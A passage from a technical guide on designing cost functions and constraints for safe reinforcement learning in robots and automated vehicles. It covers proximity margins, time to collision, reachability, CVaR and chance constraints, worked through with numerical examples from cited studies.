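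The designer should also repeat the comparison at two or three strengths of each disturbance. If the ranking of the policies changes as the noise increases, the results at the lower strengths are more relevant because they are closer to normal operation. The contact rates apply only to the simulator and its artificial noise, so the designer should use them to compare policies rather than to predict how often a robot will hurt someone. Even a simulator with realistic near misses can be wrong about crashes by a factor of more than 10,000, as in the Leeds simulation, which produced 47,304 crashes a year.

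## Putting closeness to the hazard into the training cost

A designer with a measure of closeness that predicts contact can include it in the training cost, so that training discourages near misses as well as contacts. The form of the cost matters because training tends to produce agents that exploit whatever the cost leaves out. In the formulas below, x is the clearance at one step and m is the width of a margin around the hazard. The agent is inside the margin when x is less than m.

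### Enlarging the hazard

The simplest option keeps the indicator cost but applies it to a larger region:

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x < m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding a cost whenever the agent comes within a set margin of the hazard requires no new algorithm, and it works even if the sensors detect only that the agent has crossed a line. It also gives training far more data. Robot A, which plans to pass its machine at 8 centimeters with an error of 2 centimeters, touches it about once in 32,000 passes. With a margin of 10 centimeters, it would incur a cost in 84% of its passes.

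The budget then limits how often the agent enters the margin. Under the earlier budget of 0.01, the best fixed clearance rises from 4.7 to 14.7 centimeters. If the error in deployment is 4 centimeters, the robot touches the machine about once in 8,000 passes, compared with about once in 8 without the margin.

*AutoCost* tested wider margins in Safety Gym with two algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep every update within the cost limit). With a margin three times the original size, both eventually stopped violating the constraint, but they earned much less reward than with a cost function found by automated search.

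A wide margin can also close off a narrow passage. Suppose a robot 20 centimeters wide has to drive between two hazards 50 centimeters apart. It can keep at most 15 centimeters of clearance on both sides, so every crossing incurs a cost if the margin is 20 centimeters. A flat cost then gives the robot no incentive to drive down the middle.

### Letting the cost rise inside the margin

A proximity cost can increase gradually, from 0 at the edge of the margin to 1 at contact:

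$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x}{m}\right)^p$$

The exponent p sets the shape of the cost curve. With p = 1 the curve is a straight line, and with p = 2 it rises slowly at first and then steeply, as in the term Hao added to the robot arm's reward.

The choice of exponent affects the robot's behavior. If the robot in the passage incurs a straight-line cost for each hazard, the costs add up to 0.5 both when it is 15 centimeters from each hazard and when it is 10 centimeters from one and 20 from the other, so the total still doesn't favor the middle. With squared costs, the totals are 0.125 and 0.25, so the middle is better.

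The same difference appears with a single hazard. Suppose again that each centimeter of clearance costs k units of reward and that training multiplies the cost by λ. With a straight-line cost, every extra centimeter inside the margin saves the same amount, λ/m. If that exceeds k, the robot moves all the way out to the edge of the margin. If not, it moves in until something else stops it. With a squared cost, the saving shrinks as the robot moves away, and the best clearance is

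$$x^* = m\left(1 - \frac{k\,m}{2\lambda}\right)$$

as long as λ is large enough to make this positive. With a margin of 20 centimeters and λ equal to the reward lost by adding 100 centimeters of clearance, the best clearance is 18 centimeters. A penalty of the same size for contact alone gave only 4.9.

A Lagrangian algorithm adjusts λ to meet the budget, so the designer has to choose a budget that corresponds to the desired clearance and cannot reuse one chosen for counting contacts. If each pass incurs the squared cost once, at its closest point, a budget of 0.01 corresponds to 18 centimeters and a budget of 0.25 to 10 centimeters.

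The training cost should keep a separate term for contact, because the proximity cost barely changes between a clearance of 1 centimeter and contact. *AutoCost* provides some evidence for this. Both algorithms it tested reached zero violations when trained on the benchmark's original cost together with a cost found by search. When trained on the searched cost alone, they had far fewer violations than with the original cost alone, but neither reached zero.

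### Penalizing movement toward the hazard

The cost can also depend on how the clearance changes from one step to the next:

$$c_t = \max(x_{t-1} - x_t,\; 0)$$

*AutoCost* tested this form, using the distance to the nearest hazard, after trying to reach zero violations by changing the budget. With the ordinary cost and a budget of zero, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still violated the constraint when training had converged. A budget of −1, which no policy can meet, made CPO minimize only the cost, and it then reached zero violations but lost much of its reward. The negative budget made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

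With the movement cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward again suffered. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. Reaching a goal in a cluttered arena almost always requires moving toward some hazard, so a total cost of zero is practically impossible. This probably put CPO in much the same situation as the negative budget did, although the paper doesn't test this.

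Two variants of the movement cost did worse. One drops the maximum, so that moving away from a hazard has a negative cost. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with it, which *AutoCost* attributes to the negative values. When the costs of all the steps are added, the intermediate distances cancel, and the total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. The total therefore doesn't depend on how close the agent came in between. An agent that starts 2 meters from a hazard, passes it at 1 centimeter and finishes 3 meters away has a total cost of −1.

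The other variant assigns a cost of 1 to every step that brings the agent closer to the hazard. CPO reached zero violations with it and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but both lost most of their reward. The printed formula also assigns a cost of 1 when the distance stays the same, so an agent that stands still would exceed a budget of zero.

Even the better version doesn't account for how close the agent already is. Moving from 5 meters away to 4 adds the same cost as moving from 1.01 meters to 1 centimeter, and circling a hazard at 1 centimeter adds none. Dividing the movement by the remaining clearance gives the same step a higher cost near the hazard. Apart from a factor for the length of the time step, the result is 1/TTC.

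### Time to collision in driving rewards

Driving researchers often put safety into the reward as a penalty instead of using a separate cost. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen systems whose safety term is only a penalty for collisions. They point out that such a reward gives near-collisions the same score as safer driving. It also gives a slow bump the same penalty as a fast collision with a pedestrian, although some systems correct this by increasing the penalty with speed.

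Other systems penalize a short time to collision (TTC):

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -f(\text{TTC}) & \text{if } \text{TTC} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If f is a constant, this is an enlarged hazard measured in seconds. If f is 1/TTC, the penalty increases as the collision gets nearer, but it jumps from 0 to 0.33 when TTC drops below a threshold of 3 seconds. Subtracting 1/τ removes the jump. The designer should also cap the penalty, because 1/TTC grows without limit just before a collision and a few such steps could dominate training.

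Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous term for risky driving. They consider time to collision (TTC) more suitable for this term than headway or distance, because a short TTC always requires a quick response, while a short headway may not. That is a good reason to use TTC for an alarm, but in training it does not detect tailgating when both vehicles travel at the same speed, so the reward also needs a term for following distance.

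Time headway is a poor measure of closeness in city traffic. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, note that it rises rapidly as a car's speed approaches zero. A car creeping forward at 0.1 meters per second, 2 meters behind another, has a headway of 20 seconds. They instead use a desired distance that depends on speed. For example, a rule of 2 meters plus 1.5 seconds of travel gives 2 meters at a standstill and 17 meters at 10 meters per second.

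### What the sum hides

Adding up the cost of every step can rank episodes in the wrong order. Take a straight-line cost with a margin of 20 centimeters, so that c = 1 − x/20:

| Episode | Cost per step | Total | Total with squared costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 19 cm | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| One step at 1 cm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under the straight-line total, the episode in which the agent almost touched the hazard counts as slightly safer than the one in which it barely entered the margin. Squaring the cost corrects the order here, because it now takes 361 steps at 19 centimeters to match one step at 1 centimeter. However, a long episode can easily contain that many steps.

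The summed cost also grows with the time the agent spends near a hazard, which can encourage it to hurry. Suppose a robot travels 1 meter while within 10 centimeters of a person, in a simulator with ten steps per second, and incurs an average cost of 0.5 per step. The total is 5 at 1 meter per second and 20 at 0.25 meters per second. Slowing down makes the pass less dangerous but quadruples the total cost. Multiplying each step's cost by the distance traveled in that step makes the two totals equal. To give the slow pass a lower total, the designer can replace clearance in the cost with clearance minus the speed-dependent separation distance.

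### Limiting every step

Another solution is to require each step's cost to stay below a limit D. With the straight-line cost above and D set to 0.5, the agent must keep at least 10 centimeters of clearance at every step, and it cannot make up for one close approach by staying far from the hazard for the rest of the episode.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* applies such a limit to merging and other driving tasks. Its method is a runtime shield, a program that checks each action of an already trained policy and replaces the action if the predicted proximity cost is too high. The limit changes during the episode:

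$$\text{limit}_t = \frac{\text{budget remaining}}{\text{steps remaining}} \times g_t$$

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The shield reduced collisions in all four tasks. The collision rates below are averages over four levels of changing traffic, and the distances, in the simulator's units, come from one of those levels:

| Task | Collision rate without / with shield | Minimum distance without / with shield |
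|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% / 1.2% | 25.4 / 19.8 |
| Highway | 8.6% / 0.5% | 13.9 / 11.5 |
| Intersection | 4.5% / 0.7% | 6.4 / 4.1 |
| Racetrack | 8.6% / 0.3% | 5.6 / 4.5 |

The shielded cars collided much less but came closer to other vehicles or boundaries in every task. The paper attributes this to the shield, which doesn't impose wide spacing everywhere and lets the car operate near the limit as long as the action is admissible. Longer episodes may also contribute, because if a crash ends an episode, a car that avoids crashing has more time to come close to something. Since collision rate can improve while minimum distance shrinks, a designer should report both.

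The formula can loosen the limit too much when the agent incurs little cost early in an episode. Suppose the budget is 10 for an episode of 100 steps and g stays at 1. The limit starts at 0.1, which corresponds to 18 centimeters of clearance under the straight-line cost. If the agent incurs no cost for 90 steps, the limit rises to 10/10 = 1, which permits contact. A designer can prevent this by capping the limit at a fixed value. The guarantee that every action stays within the limit also assumes that an acceptable alternative always exists, which is not true for a car already going too fast to stop.

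### Taking the worst value in the episode

The shield checks actions as they happen, whereas Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, build a limit on the worst step into training for robot hands. Most algorithms expect costs that add up, so they track the highest cost so far, M, and replace each step's cost with the amount by which it exceeds M:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\; 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t, \qquad M_0 = 0$$

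If the step costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increments are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the episode. The policy has to receive M as an input, because the same action now has a different cost depending on what happened earlier.

Zhou and colleagues first state their requirement as a limit on the average cost at each time step, but the constraint on the increments is stricter. Suppose ten episodes each have a single nonzero cost of 0.95, each at a different time step. Every episode contains a near miss, but the average cost at each of those steps is only 0.095. The average of the ten maximums is 0.95. That average can still hide a rare bad episode, so some designers apply CVaR to the maximum.

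If only the maximum counts, an agent that has taken one step with a cost of 0.9 can repeat steps at 0.8 for the rest of the episode without raising the episode's cost. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by also limiting the ordinary sum of the step costs. They report that their method satisfies the constraints better than earlier methods in simulated manipulation tasks, where the dangers include unsafe finger positions and joint limits.

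The maximum cost also provides less information for training, as Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent comes within 5 centimeters of a hazard early on and within 2 centimeters later, increasing the first distance to 15 centimeters leaves the maximum cost unchanged, so the agent gets no credit for the improvement.

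### Whether contact can still be avoided

All these costs depend on what is happening now or has already happened. Reachability analysis asks whether the agent can still avoid contact from its present position and speed. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the clearance, with negative values for contact. The reachability value is the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

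$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t)$$

For a robot driving straight at a wall, with braking as its only way to avoid a collision, this is the clearance minus the stopping distance:

$$V = x - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the robot is 20 centimeters from the wall and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. At 0.2 meters per second it needs 1 centimeter to stop, so V is 19 centimeters. At 1 meter per second it needs 25 centimeters, so V is −5 centimeters and a collision is certain, although the robot has not touched anything. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states "safe-but-infeasible" in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. A cost based on clearance alone is the same at both speeds.

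For more complicated tasks, an algorithm can learn V from experience. The value of a state is either its present margin or the best value the agent can reach at the next step, whichever is smaller:

$$V(s) = \min\Big(g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A warning can therefore spread backward from a contact to the earlier states that led to it.

This version assumes that the next state is certain. Ganai and colleagues allowed for chance by estimating the probability that a policy would ever violate a constraint. If 3 of 100 continuations lead to contact, the present state has a value of 0.03 even if the agent escapes. Their method trains the agent to maximize reward where it can avoid violations, and elsewhere to minimize total cost and try to return to safety. The estimate is close to the definition of a near miss used here, but the agent still has to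 experience some violations to learn it.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines safety and reward in one value. In effect, it caps the reward an agent can expect from an action at that action's safety value. Suppose one action has an expected reward of 50 and a safety value of 30, while another has 45 and 60. The capped values are 30 and 45, so the agent chooses the second, safer action.

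They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, with 1,500 test episodes per task. The average cost never exceeded 0.03. Constrained algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian had much higher costs in several tasks. A safety filter, which overrides an ordinary policy only near the boundary of the safe states, kept costs low in most tasks but usually earned less reward than the new method. In one hopping task, it earned 1,170 compared with the new method's 3,267. Rao and colleagues note that such filters can cause jerky behavior when the ordinary policy keeps trying to cross the boundary.

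Eight of the 11 tasks limited a robot's speed and the other three involved walking, hopping or balancing, so the experiment does not show how much clearance the method keeps from obstacles. The theory gives some reason for concern because it requires the designer to multiply the safety margin by a large constant. If that constant is 10 in the example above, the safety values become 300 and 600, the cap no longer matters, and the agent chooses the action with the smaller safety margin. With a large enough constant, the method finds the policy with the highest reward among those that never become unsafe, which may include policies that pass close to the hazard. A designer who wants more clearance should define g as clearance minus the desired margin.

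Rao and colleagues also note that the guarantees do not hold for neural networks, and that the method requires a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state. A home robot lacks that knowledge when, for example, a sofa hides a child from its camera.

### Letting an algorithm find the cost

Choosing a margin and a formula for every hazard takes work, so some researchers have tried to automate it. *AutoCost* uses a neural network with 41 parameters to turn sensor readings about nearby hazards into an extra cost. The search starts with 50 random networks, trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each one, keeps the best five and makes altered copies of them for the next round. Each round therefore takes 100 training runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

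The network this search produced assigned costs to positions just outside the hazard, much like a hand-written proximity cost. It led to zero violations with both algorithms in the original task, and also when the researchers replaced the hazard regions with pillars, changed the task to pushing a box or used a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, it worked only with PPO-Lagrangian, because CPO never learned the task.

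Two details of the search limit its value for preventing near misses. If more than a tenth of the networks in a round achieve zero violations, the search keeps those with the highest reward, which can favor policies that pass close to hazards. Also, the total of the original and added costs never fell to the budget of zero, even though violations did. The budget therefore kept pushing the policy to reduce its cost, but a designer could not use it to judge whether the policy was safe enough.

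Xue and colleagues use a language model to write the cost function. Their agent learns offline, from recorded data that contain almost no unsafe events, as when an operator always stops the robot before it hits something. They give the language model a description of the task and the safety rule, and instruct it to write a stricter cost function that also covers states close to the unsafe ones. The function must flag every one of up to 100 unsafe examples, and the share of safe data it flags must fall within a range the designer sets. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again. A learned simulation then predicts which recorded states would lead to trouble a few steps later.

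The researchers added this procedure to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. The recorded data for learning contained no unsafe events:

| Algorithm | Tasks rated safe, before / after | Average reward, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 / 15 | 0.50 / 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 / 12 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 / 8 | 0.38 / 0.19 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. Xue and colleagues also define "safe" fairly loosely. They scale the costs by 10 and accept scores of up to 1, which seems to allow about ten unsafe steps per episode. Safety was poor when they did not ask the language model for a stricter function, or when they skipped the checks. A perfect score on 100 unsafe examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a function that misses 3% of unsafe states would still pass about one time in twenty.

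Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, start from stop labels, which record only that a supervisor halted an episode and when. They train a network to predict from the episode so far whether a stop will follow. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, with a correction at the end so that the total equals the original label. If the predictions at the four steps before a stop are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The agent can then learn that trouble began at the third step.

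Violations fell roughly fivefold in a highway simulator and a robot-arm task. Gelo and colleagues found no significant loss of reward, but they compared only a few trained policies, so they could have missed a moderate loss. They also warn that the network learns which situations tend to come before a stop, not which actions cause one.

The method adds no net cost for near misses that the supervisor did not stop, because the costs in an episode without a stop must add up to zero. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.6 as the agent passes close to a hazard and then falls back, the later steps have negative costs that cancel the earlier ones. The stop rule therefore determines whether near misses count. In the highway task, the rule stopped the car whenever it came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, so near misses counted. In the arm task, only entering the hazard counted.

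### How proximity costs go wrong

An agent can reduce its proximity cost in ways the designer did not intend, and most of them look good in a log that contains only reward and cost. The table lists the common ones and what else to record:

| Behavior | What reward and cost show | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes | Very low cost and very low reward | Share of steps without movement; reward of a policy that does nothing |
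| Blocks others | Low cost, often with normal reward | Waiting time of people nearby; hard braking by vehicles behind |
| Takes long detours | Low cost, late arrival | Path length compared with the shortest acceptable path |
| Hovers just outside the threshold | Almost no cost, high reward | Many episodes with a minimum clearance or TTC just above the threshold |
| Cannot do tasks that require closeness | Good averages if such tasks are rare | Success rate for each type of task; where the agent stops |
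| Crashes to end the episode | Lower total proximity cost in episodes with a crash | Proximity cost per step, episode length and contacts, listed together |

Freezing is most likely when the budget is close to zero and almost every useful movement has a cost. Some results of Xue and colleagues are consistent with freezing. With the new cost function, CAPS had a cost of 0.00 in a running task, but its reward fell from 0.98 to 0.00. In a task of driving to a goal, its reward fell from 0.61 to 0.02. These scores do not prove that the robots stood still, because a robot can also earn nothing by moving in the wrong direction. In the experiments of Rao and colleagues, one constrained algorithm taught a four-legged robot to walk backward. Watching a few episodes would show whether the agent has frozen. If it has, the designer can raise the proximity budget or narrow the margin while keeping the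 limit on contact strict.

An agent can block other people even when it acts correctly under its own cost function. Suppose a hospital robot and a nurse, each half a meter wide, meet in a corridor 1.5 meters wide. Even if both keep to the walls, the clearance between them is only 0.5 meters, so a fixed margin of 1 meter makes the robot stop, perhaps directly in the nurse's way. By the separation formula given earlier, a robot moving at 0.25 meters per second needs only 0.38 meters, so with a speed-dependent margin it could slow down, move to the side and pass. The reward should also include a penalty for delaying other people, because otherwise the robot has no reason to pass rather than wait.

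Some detours are reasonable because they keep a robot away from hazards, like the longer path that Hao's robot arm took around the pillars. Detours become a problem when they increase the reward. Abouelazm and colleagues note that many driving rewards measure progress by speed or distance traveled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Adding a proximity cost for busy roads could then make the car circle quiet streets indefinitely. The researchers suggest rewarding progress along the planned route instead.

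When a cost stops at a fixed threshold, the agent naturally hovers just outside it. The lower minimum distances in the shielded driving tasks may be an example. Kumar and colleagues count shorter following distances as better performance because they let more cars use the road, and report that their trained cars followed more closely than human drivers without compromising safety. Hovering is harmless if the threshold leaves enough room for errors. The designer can check this by placing the agent at the threshold and applying the largest disturbances expected in deployment. If contacts occur, the margin is too narrow.

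Crashing can score better than waiting when delay is penalized. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by a fixed obstacle. If the car loses 1 point for every second of delay and 100 for a collision, hitting the obstacle scores better once the expected wait exceeds 100 seconds. A proximity cost can make this worse, because a car stopped safely behind a broken-down truck may incur that cost at every step until a crash ends the episode. A measure that falls to zero when the car has stopped removes part of the incentive to crash. The designer should also set the crash cost above the largest total the agent could incur by waiting, or use a separate constraint to limit contacts.

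Tasks that require closeness need a different cost. To hand someone a cup, a robot has to bring its gripper within a few centimeters of their hand. If this takes 30 steps inside the margin at an average cost of 0.5 per step, the handover has a total cost of 15, and a robot with a budget of 5 will hold the cup out of reach. Raising the budget to 15 would allow the handover, but it would also allow the robot to swing its elbow past the person's face for the same total cost.

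A better solution is to exempt only the intended contact. The cost can ignore the distance between the gripper and the person's hand during a handover while still counting the distance from the elbow to their face, and it can limit the gripper's speed and force instead. The exemption should start when the person requests a handover, because if the robot can start one itself, training may teach it to do so as a way to pass close to people without incurring the cost.

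## Choosing what to limit: the average, the probability or the worst episodes

A proximity cost scores each episode by how close the agent came to a hazard, even if it touched nothing. The designer still has to decide whether to limit the average cost, the probability of a bad episode or the average cost of the worst episodes. The last two limits are intended for rare dangers, but how much they help with near misses depends mostly on the cost function.

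### Three limits on the same episodes

A chance constraint names a bad event and requires its probability in an episode to stay at or below a level δ:

$$P(\text{bad event in the episode}) \le \delta$$

The event can be contact, but it can also be a clearance below 4 centimeters or an episode cost above some value.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. Its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100, four times the budget.

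Many algorithms use an equivalent formula, where C is the episode cost:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_u \Big\{ u + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

The best u is the value at risk, the cost that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. The second term adds the average amount by which the costs of those episodes exceed u.

CVaR is never lower than the average, so a limit on CVaR is at least as strict as the same limit on the average. Also, if CVaR is at most d, the cost exceeds d in no more than a fraction α of episodes.

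Readers have to check what α means in each paper. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.9 for the worst 10%. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) gives a general definition that follows the same convention, but in its working formula and experiments α is the size of the tail, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

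### When the cost is 0 or 1

If every sampled episode has zero cost, the average cost, the estimated probability of a positive cost, and the CVaR for every α are all zero. With an indicator cost, this would probably happen in robot A's 1,000 simulated passes, so none of the three limits would cause training to move the robot farther from the machine.

The limits are closely related even when some contacts do occur. Suppose the episode cost is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, as when an episode ends at the first contact. The average cost is then

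$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1\cdot p + 0\cdot(1-p) = p$$

A chance constraint on contact at level δ is therefore the same as an expected-cost constraint with a budget of δ. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) similarly defines the probability of reaching a bad state as the expectation of a cost that is 1 for a bad state and 0 otherwise, and specifies that this cost must be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a contact at step 200 would count as only 0.13.

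For CVaR, suppose p is smaller than α. The worst fraction α then contains all the episodes with contact, plus enough episodes without contact to fill it up, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{p}{\alpha}$$

If p is at least α, CVaR is 1, so requiring CVaR to be at most d, for a d below 1, is the same as requiring p to be at most αd. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the limit is one contact in 1,000 episodes instead of one in 100. An expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.001 would set the same limit. In the simulator, robot A's best fixed clearance would rise from 4.7 to 6.2 centimeters.

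The equivalence no longer holds when episodes continue after contact and their costs add up. Across ten episodes, CVaR for the worst tenth is 25 if each episode has 25 unsafe steps, and 250 if one episode has all 250, although the average is 25 in both cases. CVaR then reflects how long violations last, but still not near misses.

### When the cost has grades

Suppose robots A and B instead have a proximity cost of 1 minus the clearance divided by 20 centimeters, kept between 0 and 1 and counted once per pass, at the closest point. With planned clearances of 8 centimeters for A and 20 for B, and the same position errors as before (2 centimeters in simulation, 4 in deployment), the exact values are:

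| Quantity | A, simulation | B, simulation | A, deployment | B, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contact cost | 0.00003 | Below 10⁻²³ | 0.023 | 0.0000003 |
| Contact cost, worst 10% | 0.0003 | Below 10⁻²² | 0.23 | 0.000003 |
| Average proximity cost | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Proximity cost, worst 10% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Proximity cost distinguishes the robots after a few simulated passes, even though the simulator has too little noise. The average separates them at least as well as CVaR, because robot A passes close to the machine every time. For behavior like A's, changing the cost function matters much more than changing what the constraint limits.

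CVaR becomes useful when most episodes are fine and a few are much worse. Policies C and D, which are unrelated to the earlier robots, both finish every simulated episode without contact. C always keeps 11 centimeters of clearance. D stays at least 20 centimeters away in 95% of episodes but comes within 2 centimeters in the other 5%. Using the same proximity cost and counting only the worst step of each episode, C always has a cost of 0.45, while D has a cost of 0 in most episodes and 0.9 in the bad ones:

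| Quantity | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Chance of coming within 4 cm | 0 | 5% |
| Chance of coming within 12 cm | 100% | 5% |

D's average cost is a tenth of C's. Their CVaR at α = 0.1 is equal, because half of D's worst tenth of episodes are near misses and the other half have no cost. At α = 0.05, D's CVaR is twice C's. The ranking also depends on the shape of the cost. If the designer squares the cost, CVaR at α = 0.1 becomes 0.20 for C and 0.41 for D. A chance constraint is just as sensitive to its threshold, since C never violates a threshold of 4 centimeters but always violates one of 12.

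Which policy is really safer depends on how large the errors in deployment are. Suppose the simulator had no position error, and take D's usual clearance as exactly 20 centimeters:

| Standard deviation of position error | Contact rate, C | Contact rate, D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | About 1 in 50 million | 0.8% |
| 4 cm | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 8 cm | 8.5% | 2.6% |

With small errors, only D's rare close passes are dangerous, so a chance constraint at 4 centimeters ranks C and D correctly. With errors of 8 centimeters, C's clearance is inadequate in every episode, and the average ranks them correctly. A designer who doesn't know the size of the errors shouldn't rely on only one of these quantities.

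### Matching the limit to the worry

The best choice depends on how harm occurs:

| Worry | Limit to start with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many small exposures add up, such as wear or disturbance to people nearby | Average of the summed cost | A few very bad episodes |
| One named event must stay rare, such as contact with a person | Chance constraint on that event | How severe the event is |
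| Some episodes are much worse than others | CVaR of a graded cost | How close the agent comes in ordinary episodes |
| No step may cross a line | Limit on every step, or a shield | Whether a safe action always exists |

Each limit also permits behavior the designer may not want. Under a chance constraint or a limit on the worst step alone, an agent that has already come within 4 centimeters of a hazard has no reason to move away again. CVaR ignores changes outside the tail, so Policy D could reduce its usual clearance from 20 centimeters to 3 and its CVaR for the worst 5% would still be 0.9.

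Designers can combine limits to close such gaps. For example, a home robot could have a chance constraint on contact with people, a CVaR limit on proximity cost in the worst episodes and a looser limit on average proximity cost. Each additional limit makes training harder and may leave no policy that satisfies them all.

A CVaR limit on a graded cost also restricts how often the agent can come very close. A clearance below 4 centimeters means a cost above 0.8. If CVaR for the worst 10% is at most 0.45, clearance can fall below 4 centimeters in at most 0.1 × 0.45/0.8 of episodes, or 5.6%. Policy D comes this close in 5% of episodes, just under that bound. A designer who finds 5% too often needs a lower CVaR limit, a smaller α or a separate chance constraint.

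### Training with a chance constraint

The obvious way to train with a chance constraint is to give each episode a 1 if it contains the bad event and a 0 otherwise. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that this tends to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead use a cost that adds up over steps and is strict enough to guarantee that the chance constraint is met.

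The guarantee comes from a simple inequality. If U is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then U is at least 1 whenever the episode contains any unsafe step, so

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[U]$$

If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, the probability of an unsafe episode is also at most δ. The summed constraint therefore guarantees the chance constraint, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose a drone chooses 100 actions per second and each unsafe episode includes half a second in the forbidden area, or 50 unsafe steps. With δ = 0.01, the summed constraint allows only one unsafe episode in 5,000, whereas the chance constraint allows one in 100.

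Mestres and colleagues also add a small cost near the boundary of the safe region. If an episode has N steps and h measures how far inside the safe region the agent is, their constraint without discounting comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[U] + \frac{\delta}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{safe steps}} e^{-h}\Big] \le \delta$$

The second term is a proximity cost. It is highest at the boundary, where h is zero, and shrinks as the agent moves away. An agent that spends every episode at the boundary without crossing it uses the entire allowance δ, but still satisfies the constraint because the term can never exceed δ. The term therefore encourages clearance without requiring it, and a designer who wants a minimum clearance should include it in the definition of the safe region.

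Discounting later steps, which Mestres and colleagues found worked better in practice, also weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9999 raises the guaranteed limit on the probability only slightly, to 1.05%. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The designer can restore the guarantee by tightening the constraint.

The training algorithm limits its search to updates that it estimates will keep the policy safe or make an unsafe policy safer. Among these, it looks for the one closest to the update that would improve the reward fastest. Mestres and colleagues tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They defined safety for the humanoid using limits that included a minimum body height while squatting, and for the drone in terms of obstacles and the edge of the arena.

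In simulation, with five training runs per method, the method produced fewer episodes with a violation than plain PPO in every task. On the squatting task, it was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian and performed similarly. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well on that task when the penalty had the right weight, but the right weight varied by task. The policies transferred to the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments did not meet some assumptions of the theory, including the number of episodes required for each update. The results show that the method can work, but they do not establish that the robots met a particular probability limit.

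### Training with a limit on the worst episodes

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a critic, a neural network that predicts future reward or cost from the current state and action. An ordinary critic predicts only the average, so CVaR methods usually train one that predicts something about the whole distribution.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, originally assumed that future costs have a Gaussian distribution. Its critic predicts the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, from which CVaR follows:

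$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For the worst 10%, the formula gives the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. Kim and Oh make the same assumption but replace WCSAC's Lagrangian penalty with updates that keep the new policy close to earlier ones.

The Gaussian assumption can fail badly for rare near misses. Policy D's worst-step cost has a mean of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.196, so the formula gives a CVaR of 0.45 for the worst 5% of episodes, half the true value of 0.90.

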